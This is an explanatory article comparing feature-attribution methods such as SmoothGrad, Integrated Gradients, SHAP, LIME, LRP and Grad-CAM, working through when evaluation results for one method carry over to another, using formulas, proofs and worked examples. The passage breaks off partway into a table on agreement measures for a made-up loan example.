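# Do evaluation results for one saliency-map method hold for other attribution methods?

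## Attribution methods, their tests, and what it means for a result to transfer

An attribution method takes a trained model and one input and scores each feature of the input for its contribution to the model's output. The features can be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence or the columns of a spreadsheet. For images, people usually lay the scores over the picture as a heatmap, called a saliency map. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods. They use the maps to check whether a classifier relies on the object or the background, to look for faults in a model and, more recently, to monitor a model while it runs.

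Studies often test one method and then speak of saliency maps in general. In *ThirdEye*, Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) built a monitor for self-driving software that raises an alarm when the driving network's saliency maps start to look unusual. In a simulator, it caught most failures before they happened. They computed every map with SmoothGrad and warn that the tool's effectiveness may change with another method. Because the experiment used only SmoothGrad, it cannot show whether the finding applies to saliency maps in general, only to SmoothGrad, or only to SmoothGrad on one driving network. Whether the finding is likely to hold for another method depends on what that method computes, and the common methods compute rather different things.

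The model output to be explained is $f(x)$, a single number. For an image classifier it is usually the score of one class, and for a driving network it could be the steering angle. The input $x$ has $d$ features, $x_1$ to $x_d$.

### Local sensitivity

The simplest score is the input gradient:

$$G_i(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

This is the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ changes by a tiny amount and the other features stay fixed. One backward pass computes it for all pixels. Some people plot the signed value and others the absolute value. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) got clearer pictures from absolute values on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They think this is probably because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark background produce gradients of opposite sign, though both are evidence for "ball".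 On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that are always white, the useful information is in the positive gradients.

Gradient maps tend to look like static. Smilkov and colleagues took a photograph and changed it by so little that a person could not tell the first version from the last. The network classified every version correctly, yet the partial derivatives for a single pixel swung widely along the way. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the swings out:

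$$\mathrm{SG}_i(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} G_i(x+\epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

The user makes $n$ copies of the input, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, computes the gradient for each copy and averages the gradients. Smilkov and colleagues found that a $\sigma$ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that the maps hardly changed beyond 50 copies.

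Two papers can both report results for SmoothGrad but compute different quantities, because not everyone uses the same formula. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) take the absolute values of the gradients before averaging. If a pixel's gradient is $+1$ in half of the noisy copies and $-1$ in the other half, the original formula gives it 0 and the survey's formula gives it 1. Sarpong and Commey also point out that the signed average is exactly the gradient of a blurred version of the model (one whose output at $x$ is the mean of $f$ over the noise), while the average of absolute values is not the gradient of any such blurred model.

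A second weakness of gradients is that they can be 0 for an input that contributed to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, even though changing $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. SmoothGrad's added noise barely helps. With $\sigma = 0.5$, only about 2% of the noisy copies land on the sloping part, so the score is near 0.02. A score of 0 correctly describes the effect of a small change in $x$, but it is a poor measure of what $x$ contributed.

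### Contribution relative to a reference input

Gradient times Input is the cheapest attempt at a contribution:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model $y = \sum_i w_i x_i$, the product $w_i x_i$ is exactly what feature $i$ adds to the total. Gradient times Input extends this idea to nonlinear networks, implicitly comparing the input with one of all zeros. Smilkov and colleagues note that if black is encoded as 0, the pixels of a black ball on a white background always score 0, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball. On the flat function above, the score is still 0.

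Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, makes the comparison explicit. The user picks a reference input $x'$, such as a black image, and the score is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In practice, a program computes the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$, averages the gradients, and multiplies each feature's average by the change in that feature. The scores then add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness. For the flat function with reference 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the average is one half. Multiplying by the change of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

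The drawback is that the attribution depends on the reference. Sarpong and Commey work through $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$, where two references give different but correct attributions. With $(0,0)$ as the reference, each feature gets one half. With $(1,0)$, the second feature gets all the credit because only it has changed.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Here the features are the players:

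$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all features, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The formula averages the change in output when feature $i$ is added, over every possible order of adding the features one at a time. An exact calculation needs the output for all $2^d$ subsets of the $d$ features, which is infeasible for images, so SHAP methods estimate the values by sampling or other shortcuts. They also need a definition of "absent". A method might give an absent feature its value from a reference input or average over the values the feature has in real data, and these choices give different scores when features are correlated.

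Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can give different attributions even with the same reference input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f = \min(x_1,x_2)$ with reference $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ all the credit because $x_1$ is always smaller than $x_2$ along the straight line from the reference to the input. The Shapley calculation changes the features from their reference values to their input values one at a time. The output rises only when the second feature is changed, whichever that is, so each feature gets one half. They concede that preferring one result to the other is "somewhat subjective".

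LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) works on models whose insides nobody can see. As Abhishek and Kamath (2022), in *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision*, a review of explainable AI, describe it, LIME hides parts of the image to produce many variants, gives more weight to variants close to the original, and fits a simple linear model $g$ to the outputs:

$$\min_{g}\ \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(x_z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

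Here $z$ lists which patches are visible, $x_z$ is the resulting image, $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight for closeness, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty on complicated models. The coefficients of $g$ are the scores, one for each patch. LIME belongs with the contribution methods, despite the "local" in its name, because hiding a patch is a large change to the image and the score compares the patch with whatever replaces it. Occlusion is a simpler, related method that slides a grey square over the image and records how far the output drops at each position.

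Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the output and hands it back through the network, layer by layer. In its basic form,

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$$

where $R_j$ is the relevance that neuron $j$ holds, $x_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in the layer below and $w_{ij}$ is the weight between them. If neuron $j$ holds a relevance of 6 and received 2 units of signal from one neuron and 1 from another, it hands back 4 and 2. Nothing gets lost on the way, so the scores at the input add up to $f(x)$. The division goes wrong when the denominator is close to zero, and variants of the rule add a small constant there or give extra weight to positive contributions.

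Because LRP works through the layers, its scores can depend on how the network is built as well as on what it computes. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that LRP can give different scores to two networks whose outputs agree on every input. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) makes the same point and lists SmoothGrad and SHAP among the methods that avoid the problem. Sarpong and Commey conclude that LRP also avoids it under its standard rules on certain families of architecture. An LRP user would still have to check whether their own network and rules are affected.

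### Region-level evidence in a late layer

Grad-CAM is for convolutional networks, the standard image models of the 2010s. Each layer of such a network turns the image into a stack of small grids called feature maps, and each grid registers where some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM usually takes the last convolutional layer, where the grids are coarse and the patterns complex, and computes

$$L_{(a,b)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{(a,b)}\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{a,b}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{(a,b)}}$$

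$A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map and $Z$ is the number of positions in the grid. The weight $\alpha_k$ is the average gradient of the class score over that map, so a pattern that raises the class score gets a large weight. The method adds up the weighted maps, sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the photograph. If the grid is 7 by 7, the saliency map is enlarged from just 49 numbers. It also omits evidence against the class. A fine-grained gradient map of the same image is therefore very unlikely to look similar, even if both maps are flawless.

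Each of these methods also has at least one setting that the user chooses, so a result for Integrated Gradients, for example, strictly applies only to Integrated Gradients with the reference input that was tested.

| Method | What gets a score | Sum of the scores | What the user sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | each feature | no fixed meaning | signed or absolute values |
| SmoothGrad | each feature | no fixed meaning | number of copies, noise level, signed or absolute values |
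| Gradient times Input | each feature | $f(x)$, if the model is linear with no constant term | which value counts as zero |
| Integrated Gradients | each feature | $f(x)-f(x')$ | reference input, number of steps |
| Shapley values | each feature or group | output with all present, less output with all absent | meaning of "absent", number of samples |
| LIME | each patch | no exact total in general | patches, replacement value, weighting |
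| LRP | each feature | $f(x)$ | rule for each layer |
| Grad-CAM | each position in a coarse grid | no fixed meaning | layer |

### Tests, and two meanings of a good map

Researchers test attribution methods in four broad ways. They randomise the model by replacing its trained weights with random numbers, then check whether the map changes. In the deletion test, they remove features in order of score and record how the output changes. They also compare the map with a known answer, for instance by planting a clue in the training data, confirming that the model relies on it, and checking whether the map highlights it. Finally, they give the maps to a person or program performing a task, such as finding a bug, and measure whether performance improves.

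A good evaluation score can mean that a map is faithful or that it is plausible, and the literature has often conflated the two. Faithfulness is how well the attribution scores reflect what the model used, and plausibility is how well they match what a person would point to. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues show an image of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, where Integrated Gradients highlights some of the leaf. A common metric measures how much of the total attribution falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object, so it counts the leaf pixels as errors. But the leaf may well have helped the network recognise the butterfly, in which case the metric penalises the map for being faithful.

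Smilkov and colleagues first tested SmoothGrad for plausibility. They had no correct answer to compare with, so they looked at a random sample of 200 images and judged by eye whether the highlights fell on the object and not on the background. SmoothGrad did consistently better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. They acknowledged that this leaves a gap, because nobody can tell in advance whether the speckle in a raw gradient map is an artefact or a true picture of how the network classifies. If a network does depend on scattered pixels, smoothing improves the map's appearance but makes it less accurate.

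Measuring faithfulness is harder because a bad score can have several causes. If removing high-scoring pixels does not lower the output, the attribution may be wrong, the model may behave erratically, or the altered image may be unlike anything the model saw in training. Sundararajan and colleagues report that no experimental test they could think of separated these cases, so they turned to mathematical requirements instead.

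### Four kinds of transfer

A result transfers if it still holds after a change in the method, the metric, the data and model, or how the maps are used. If it holds after one of these changes, we still know rather little about whether it will hold after the others.

Stocco and colleagues leave open whether results transfer across methods. In the flat function example, the finding "this feature gets a score of 0" holds for the input gradient and Gradient times Input, nearly holds for SmoothGrad when the noise is small, and fails for Integrated Gradients. This follows from the formulas, since the first three methods depend only on the function at or near $x$, while Integrated Gradients compares $x$ with a distant point. Results can also transfer where one might not expect it. Smilkov and colleagues applied their noise averaging to Integrated Gradients and to guided backpropagation (a variant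 of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back), and the maps became more coherent in both cases, again as judged by eye.

A result transfers across metrics if a different test gives the same result for the same methods, model and images. The butterfly example gives reason to doubt that this always happens, because a map that includes the leaf might do well on a deletion test and badly on a test against the box.

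The original SmoothGrad experiments give some reason for caution about transferring results across data and models. The recommended noise range generally worked well for Inception, the photograph classifier used in the experiments, but the best level varied from image to image. Smoothing had its largest effect when a plain background surrounded the object. The better choice between signed and absolute values, as noted above, differed between photographs and white digits.

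People tend to overlook transfer across uses, meaning whether a result for one use of a saliency map holds for another. A failure monitor needs a number computed from the map that changes before the model fails, and it matters little whether the map highlights the right pixels. An auditor checking whether a model relies on a forbidden feature does need the right pixels. A method could therefore work well for the monitor but mislead the auditor, or the reverse.

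### Rank correlation

Comparisons of methods often end in a ranking, and the usual way to say how far a ranking survived a change is a rank correlation. Spearman's version, for $m$ items without ties, is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

where $\delta_i$ is the number of places by which item $i$ moved. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give $-1$, and unrelated ones give something near 0 on average.

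Suppose that one metric ranks four methods A, B, C, D and a second metric ranks them B, A, D, C. Every method has moved by one place, so the squared rank differences add up to 4 and $\rho = 1 - 24/60 = 0.6$. The top method is different despite this fairly high correlation, and the top method is all that matters to someone who only wants to know which one to use. Conversely, the ranking A, D, C, B has a correlation of just 0.2 with A, B, C, D, even though A is first in both. With so few methods, a correlation of 0.6 can also easily arise by chance, since five of the 24 possible orders of four items have a correlation of at least 0.6 with any given order.

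Researchers apply the same formula to pairs of maps, ranking pixels or words instead of methods. The sign convention matters here too. Suppose one map gives three features scores of 3, 1 and $-5$. The third feature ranks last by signed value but first by absolute value, and the correlation between the two rankings is $-0.5$, even though both come from the same map.

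## Theory: when methods must agree and when they cannot

If two attribution methods provably give the same scores, a finding about one also applies to the other, with no new experiment needed. Researchers have proved this for several pairs of methods, but each proof holds only for certain models or settings.

### Where the formulas coincide

The simplest case is a linear model, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$. Its gradient with respect to feature $i$ is $w_i$ everywhere, so the input gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, both give $w_i$. Gradient times Input gives $w_i x_i$. Integrated Gradients from a reference of zero also gives $w_i x_i$, because the average of a constant gradient is that constant. Shapley values are $w_i x_i$ too, because switching feature $i$ from 0 to $x_i$ adds $w_i x_i$ to the output no matter which features are already present.

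The weight and the weight times the input can rank features differently. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The gradient ranks the second investment higher. But if the person put 10,000 into the first and 500 into the second, their contributions (weight times input) are 10,500 and 5,000, so the first ranks higher. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient is useful for deciding where the next pound should go and the contributions show where the capital came from.

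A second case of agreement covers ReLU networks without biases (a bias is a constant that a layer adds to its weighted sums). If we multiply the input of such a network by a positive number $\alpha$, every weighted sum grows by the same factor, and so does the output: $f(\alpha x) = \alpha f(x)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $x_i$ gives

$$\alpha\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\alpha x) = \alpha\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

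so the gradient is constant along the line from zero to $x$, and Integrated Gradients from zero equals Gradient times Input. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) has a more general version for models with $f(\alpha x) = \alpha^k f(x)$. There the gradient grows as $\alpha^{k-1}$ along the line, and Integrated Gradients is Gradient times Input divided by $k$, which leaves the ranking of the features unchanged.

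This equality holds only if the reference is zero and $f$ is the raw class score, because converting scores to probabilities destroys the scaling. Biases also break the equality. The flat function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ has them, which is why Gradient times Input gave 0 there and Integrated Gradients gave 1. Shapley values can differ from the other two methods even without biases. The function $\min(x_1,x_2) = x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ has no biases, but in the earlier example at $(1,3)$, Gradient times Input gives the same scores as Integrated Gradients, and Shapley values give different ones.

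LRP equals Gradient times Input on ReLU networks. Ancona and colleagues show that LRP is Gradient times Input with the derivative $h'(z)$ of each neuron's activation function $h$ replaced by the ratio of the neuron's output to its input, $h(z)/z$. For a ReLU, both are 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) builds on this equivalence. Sarpong and Commey state it only for networks without biases. That condition is safer because the version of LRP in Ancona and colleagues' proof includes the biases in its denominators, while the basic rule does not. With a sigmoid activation, which outputs 0.5 at $z=0$, the ratio becomes very large near zero, and Ancona and colleagues found that LRP then concentrated its scores on a few features. A result that holds for both methods on a ReLU network may therefore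 fail for one of them on a network with a different activation function.

Most real networks are not linear, but one might hope that nearly linear ones make the methods nearly agree. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove something of this sort. They consider methods that are complete, give 0 to a feature that never affects the output, and are linear in the sense that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. (These conditions still allow more than one method. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* adds a fourth, called symmetric monotonicity, to single out Integrated Gradients.) For inputs between 0 and 1, any such method gives

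$$\phi_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) + r_i, \qquad \lVert r\rVert \le \frac{L\,d\,M}{2}$$

where $M$ is the largest curvature of the model and $L$ limits how much the scores can change when the model's outputs change slightly. With little curvature, all these methods are close to Gradient times Input and so to each other.

The bound is less useful for practical networks than it seems. Integrated Gradients has no finite $L$. Adding the ripple $\varepsilon\sin(k(x_1-x_2))$ to a model changes its output by at most $\varepsilon$, but changes the first feature's score at $(1,1)$, with reference $(0,0)$, by $\varepsilon k$, and $k$ can be arbitrarily large. A direct calculation does bound the remainder for Integrated Gradients by $M\sqrt{d}/2$. The bigger problem is $M$, because a ReLU has a sharp corner where the curvature is infinite. Taimeskhanov and Garreau avoid this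 by smoothing the network slightly, but $M$ grows as they smooth it less. They suggest that known faults of Gradient times Input, such as its tendency to act like an edge detector, may carry over to every method that meets their conditions. For ReLU networks the bound is too loose to establish this, so each method would still have to be checked for these faults.

### SmoothGrad and a version of LIME

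Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that SmoothGrad and a simplified LIME compute the same thing, although SmoothGrad needs the model's gradients and LIME needs only its outputs. Their variant, C-LIME (continuous LIME), draws noisy copies $a$ of the input from the same Gaussian as SmoothGrad, records $f(a)$ for each, and fits a linear model by ordinary least squares.

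With one feature, the least-squares slope is $\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a))/\sigma^2$. Stein's lemma for Gaussian variables gives $\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a)) = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[f'(a)]$, so the slope equals the average gradient, which is SmoothGrad. With many features and noise covariance $\Sigma$, least squares and SmoothGrad both give $\Sigma^{-1}\mathrm{cov}(a,f(a))$ in expectation.

Any property proved for the expected scores of one method therefore also holds for the other. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if the model's gradient is never longer than $G$, moving the input a distance $r$ changes the expected SmoothGrad scores by at most $Gr/(2\sigma)$. The same limit holds for C-LIME.

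The proof does not establish the same result for LIME as people use it on photographs, because C-LIME has no patches, closeness weights or penalty on complicated models. The proof also concerns the signed average, so it does not apply to SmoothGrad with absolute values.

Whether the two methods agree also depends on sample size. On one simulated and two real datasets, with 2 to 15 features and small networks, Agarwal and colleagues found that the two methods gave nearly the same scores with about 100 noisy copies. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, and least squares cannot determine that many coefficients from 100 copies. SmoothGrad can produce a usable map from 50 copies, so on images the two methods may give very different results at practical sample sizes, even if they are equal in theory.

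### A function on which the methods disagree

Take

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \min(2x_1,\,1) + 0.3\,x_2$$

at the input $(1,1)$. The first term rises until $x_1$ reaches 0.5 and is flat afterwards. The gradient at $(1,1)$ is therefore $(0, 0.3)$. For Integrated Gradients from zero, the gradient for $x_1$ is 2 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, which averages to 1, and the scores are $(1, 0.3)$.

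SmoothGrad's score for $x_1$ is twice the share of noisy copies that land below 0.5. The score is about 0.05 with $\sigma = 0.25$, which puts that threshold two standard deviations away, and 0.32 with $\sigma = 0.5$, which puts it one standard deviation away.

| Method and setting | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0 | 0.3 | $x_2$ |
| Gradient times Input | 0 | 0.3 | $x_2$ |
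| SmoothGrad, $\sigma = 0.25$ | 0.05 | 0.3 | $x_2$ |
| SmoothGrad, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 0.32 | 0.3 | $x_1$ |
| Integrated Gradients, reference $(0,0)$ | 1 | 0.3 | $x_1$ |
| Integrated Gradients, reference $(0.5,0)$ | 0 | 0.3 | $x_2$ |
| Shapley values, reference $(0,0)$ | 1 | 0.3 | $x_1$ |

Changing SmoothGrad's noise level $\sigma$ can alter its ranking here as much as switching to another method does. The ranking flips at a $\sigma$ of about 0.48. The usual advice is to set $\sigma$ to 10% to 20% of the feature range. If the features run from 0 to 1, this keeps $\sigma$ at or below 0.2, too low for the ranking to flip. If they run from 0 to 3, it allows $\sigma$ from 0.3 to 0.6, so two people who both follow the advice can report opposite rankings. Integrated Gradients also reverses its ranking when the reference for $x_1$ moves from 0 to 0.5, because the model's output does not change as $x_1$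 goes from 0.5 to 1.

### Attribution as local approximation

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, explain such disagreements by treating eight methods as versions of one procedure. Each replaces the model $f$ near the input $x$ with a simple model $g$, usually a linear one, from some class $\mathcal{G}$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal{Z}}\big[\ell(f,g,x,\xi)\big]$$

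$\mathcal{Z}$ is a distribution of changes $\xi$ to the input, which defines the neighbourhood, and $\ell$ is a loss that measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ there. For SmoothGrad, the neighbourhood is Gaussian noise and the loss is the squared distance between the gradients of $f$ and $g$. A linear $g$ has the same gradient everywhere, so the average loss is smallest when that gradient is the mean of $f$'s gradients over the neighbourhood.

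| Method | Neighbourhood | What $g$ has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Gaussian noise, shrinking to nothing | gradients |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise | gradients |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise | outputs |
| Integrated Gradients | the input scaled by a random factor from 0 to 1 | gradients |
| Gradient times Input | the input scaled by a factor close to 1 | gradients |
| LIME | random sets of features switched off, LIME's weights | outputs |
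| KernelSHAP (Shapley values by regression) | random sets of features switched off, Shapley weights | outputs |
| Occlusion | one feature singled out at a time | outputs |

A no-free-lunch theorem follows from this account. Let $d(f,\mathcal{G})$ be the smallest worst-case loss that any simple model in $\mathcal{G}$ can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation $g^*$ fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its loss is at least $d(f,\mathcal{G})$. Since $g^*$ belongs to $\mathcal{G}$, its worst loss over all inputs cannot be below $d(f,\mathcal{G})$, so any neighbourhood containing that worst input satisfies the bound.

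In the two-feature function, the gradient at $(1,1)$ corresponds to the approximation $1 + 0.3x_2$, which is exact wherever $x_1$ is at least 0.5 but wrong by 1 at $x_1 = 0$. Even the best linear approximation for $x_1$ between 0 and 1 is wrong by 0.25 somewhere. If $f$ is linear, $d(f,\mathcal{G})$ is 0 and one explanation can be right everywhere.

The theorem guarantees only that a bad neighbourhood exists. That neighbourhood may be far from any input a user cares about, and perhaps no existing method uses it. So the theorem does not imply that SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients disagree on a given photograph, or that a result for one does not hold for the other.

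Han and colleagues' experiment is more directly useful for judging whether results transfer between methods. They trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 features of a country, then either zeroed the features that each method scored lowest or added Gaussian noise to them. If a method is good, changing these features should barely change the prediction. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient times Input did best with zeros, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best with noise. The pattern was the same on a dataset of credit applications. When a test replaces features with zeros, its ranking of methods may therefore partly reflect the choice of replacement value.

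They also recommend the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME for continuous data, because on a linear model these three return the weights $w_i$, while the other five methods return $w_i x_i$. This seems too strong to me as general advice, or at least it assumes that the user wants the weights. In the investment example, someone asking where the capital came from would choose one of the other five.

The framework leaves out Grad-CAM, its variant Grad-CAM++, guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT (a relative of LRP that uses a reference input), so the theorem does not apply to them. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) nevertheless cites it to argue that researchers should limit claims about stable explanations to the method they tested. The paper's own experiment with Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM, another relative of Grad-CAM, supports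 the argument better. It measured how much the maps of three chest X-ray classifiers still overlapped after further training. InceptionV3 scored highest with LayerCAM (0.777, against 0.699 for DenseNet201), and DenseNet201 scored highest with Grad-CAM++ (0.690, against 0.643 for InceptionV3). Only these two swapped places, since ResNet50V2 came last with both methods, although the paper calls the result a complete reversal.

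### The same score for opposite behaviour

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) is about a user who sees only the attribution scores and wants to know how the model behaves near the input. The user might ask whether a higher income would raise a loan applicant's chances of approval, or whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

The main theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means that the feature scores add up to the difference between the model's output at $x$ and its average output on the reference inputs. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients (under mild smoothness conditions) and SHAP have both properties. The theorem also assumes that some reference inputs lie outside the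 neighbourhood of $x$ in question, and that the class of possible models includes functions that, near $x$, behave in either of the ways the user wants to tell apart and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks satisfy this last condition.

Suppose the user applies any rule at all to the scores to decide between two behaviours. Let specificity be the rule's worst-case probability of recognising the first behaviour, and sensitivity its worst-case probability of recognising the second. Then

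$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

and a coin toss already achieves 1.

An example with one feature shows why. Suppose the input is 1 and the reference is 0, so completeness fixes the score at $f(1)-f(0)$. Model A is $f(x) = x$. Model B is $2-x$ from 0.9 upwards and a straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(0.9, 1.1)$ below that. Both models output 0 at 0 and 1 at 1, so both get a score of 1, but near the input A rises and B falls. Changing the function between the reference and the input in this way can combine any local behaviour with any score. With more features, linearity reduces the problem to the one-feature case.

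Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both of the theorem's requirements, and its proof uses models on which all complete and linear methods give identical scores. The theorem therefore does not support Sarpong and Commey's summary that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements and that this makes disagreement between methods unavoidable.

The theorem does not cover SmoothGrad. Agarwal and colleagues proved that SmoothGrad is linear, but it is not complete, because on a linear model its scores add up to the sum of the weights. With $\sigma = 0.03$, it gives about 1 for model A and $-1$ for model B, so it distinguishes the two models.

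A similar construction can still defeat SmoothGrad. Take a model that falls with slope $-1$ up to 1.1 and then climbs steeply. About 0.04% of the noisy copies land on the climb, and if its slope is roughly 4,700, the SmoothGrad score is 1, the same as for model A. With more noise ($\sigma = 0.1$), a slope of about 12 is enough. So SmoothGrad has no worst-case guarantee over a rich class of models either, but when the noise is small, only a much steeper model defeats it. Limiting the model's slope would exclude that model, but Bilodeau and colleagues note that complete and linear methods still fail under such a limit.

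They also prove that the plain gradient can detect whether sufficiently small changes to a feature matter. In their proof, how small the changes must be depends on the model. If the neighbourhood's size is fixed in advance, a rich class contains models that are flat at $x$ but bend elsewhere in the neighbourhood, and the gradient at $x$ cannot distinguish these from models that stay flat.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows that whether a gradient is informative depends on the model class. If the model could be any polynomial, its output and gradient at one point don't restrict its outputs at any finite set of other points, because some polynomial fits every combination of these values. But if the curvature is at most $\beta$ and the output rises with slope $s$ in some direction, a step of length $\lambda$ in that direction raises the output by at least $\lambda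 s - \beta\lambda^2/2$. This bound is positive for every step shorter than $2s/\beta$, so the gradient is informative.

Worst cases might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For the simple models $ax^n - x$ with a random $a$, they prove that the sign of any complete and linear attribution at $x=1$ is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time, for reference inputs in a certain range. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used the attribution scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

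The image result is weaker evidence about saliency maps than it looks. Each feature was a single pixel, while people usually read a map by region. The version of LIME they tested was also close to C-LIME, with Gaussian noise and no patches. Finally, the notation indicates that the 0.1 in their noise setting is a variance. If so, $\sigma$ was about 0.32 for pixels between 0 and 1, which is above the usual range for SmoothGrad and wider than the neighbourhood they asked about.

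Their alternative is to query the model directly. For example, they calculate how many evaluations it would take to test whether a 5% change in any of ten watermark pixels can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 would detect a sensitive model over 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided the model's slope is at most 1. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method is practical for testing a specific suspicion about a few features, but not for a whole photograph.

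*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, on how stable feature rankings can be when a model is retrained. Suppose two columns of a dataset are nearly identical. One training run may produce a model that relies mostly on the first column, and another run an equally accurate model that relies mostly on the second. If a ranking is complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features without ties, and faithful to each model, it must change from one model to the other, so it cannot also be stable. This holds for every attribution method, including SmoothGrad, but only across models that rank the features differently. It does not determine whether two methods agree on a single trained network.

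## Comparing the outputs of different methods

The proofs cover only a few pairs of methods, and often only for restricted kinds of models. To learn about the other pairs, researchers run several methods on the same model and input and compare the scores. They first have to decide how different two sets of scores must be to count as a disagreement.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) bases its definition of disagreement on interviews with 25 data scientists at three American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen the methods disagree. The sample was small, although Elangovan and Ting cite the 84% as coming from "a large practitioner study". Krishna and colleagues also recruited the participants through explainability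 groups and mailing lists at their companies, and such people are more likely than most to run two methods and notice a conflict.

Nearly all interviewees (24) thought the raw scores of different methods were not comparable. They looked instead at whether two methods picked the same top features, usually the top 5 to 10, and whether these had the same signs and order. Many also checked the order of two particular features, such as salary and credit score in a loan decision.

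### Measuring agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Let $T_a$ be the $k$ features with the largest absolute scores under method $a$, and let $r_a(i)$ be the rank of feature $i$ and $s_a(i)$ its sign. Then

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|T_a\cap T_b|}{k}$$

$$\text{rank agreement} = \frac{|\{i\in T_a\cap T_b : r_a(i)=r_b(i)\}|}{k}$$

$$\text{sign agreement} = \frac{|\{i\in T_a\cap T_b : s_a(i)=s_b(i)\}|}{k}$$

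Signed rank agreement requires both the rank and the sign to match. The other two measures, Spearman's rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, don't depend on $k$ and can use any set of features the user cares about. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

Here is a made-up loan application with six features, ranked by absolute score:

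| Feature | SmoothGrad | Rank | Integrated Gradients | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
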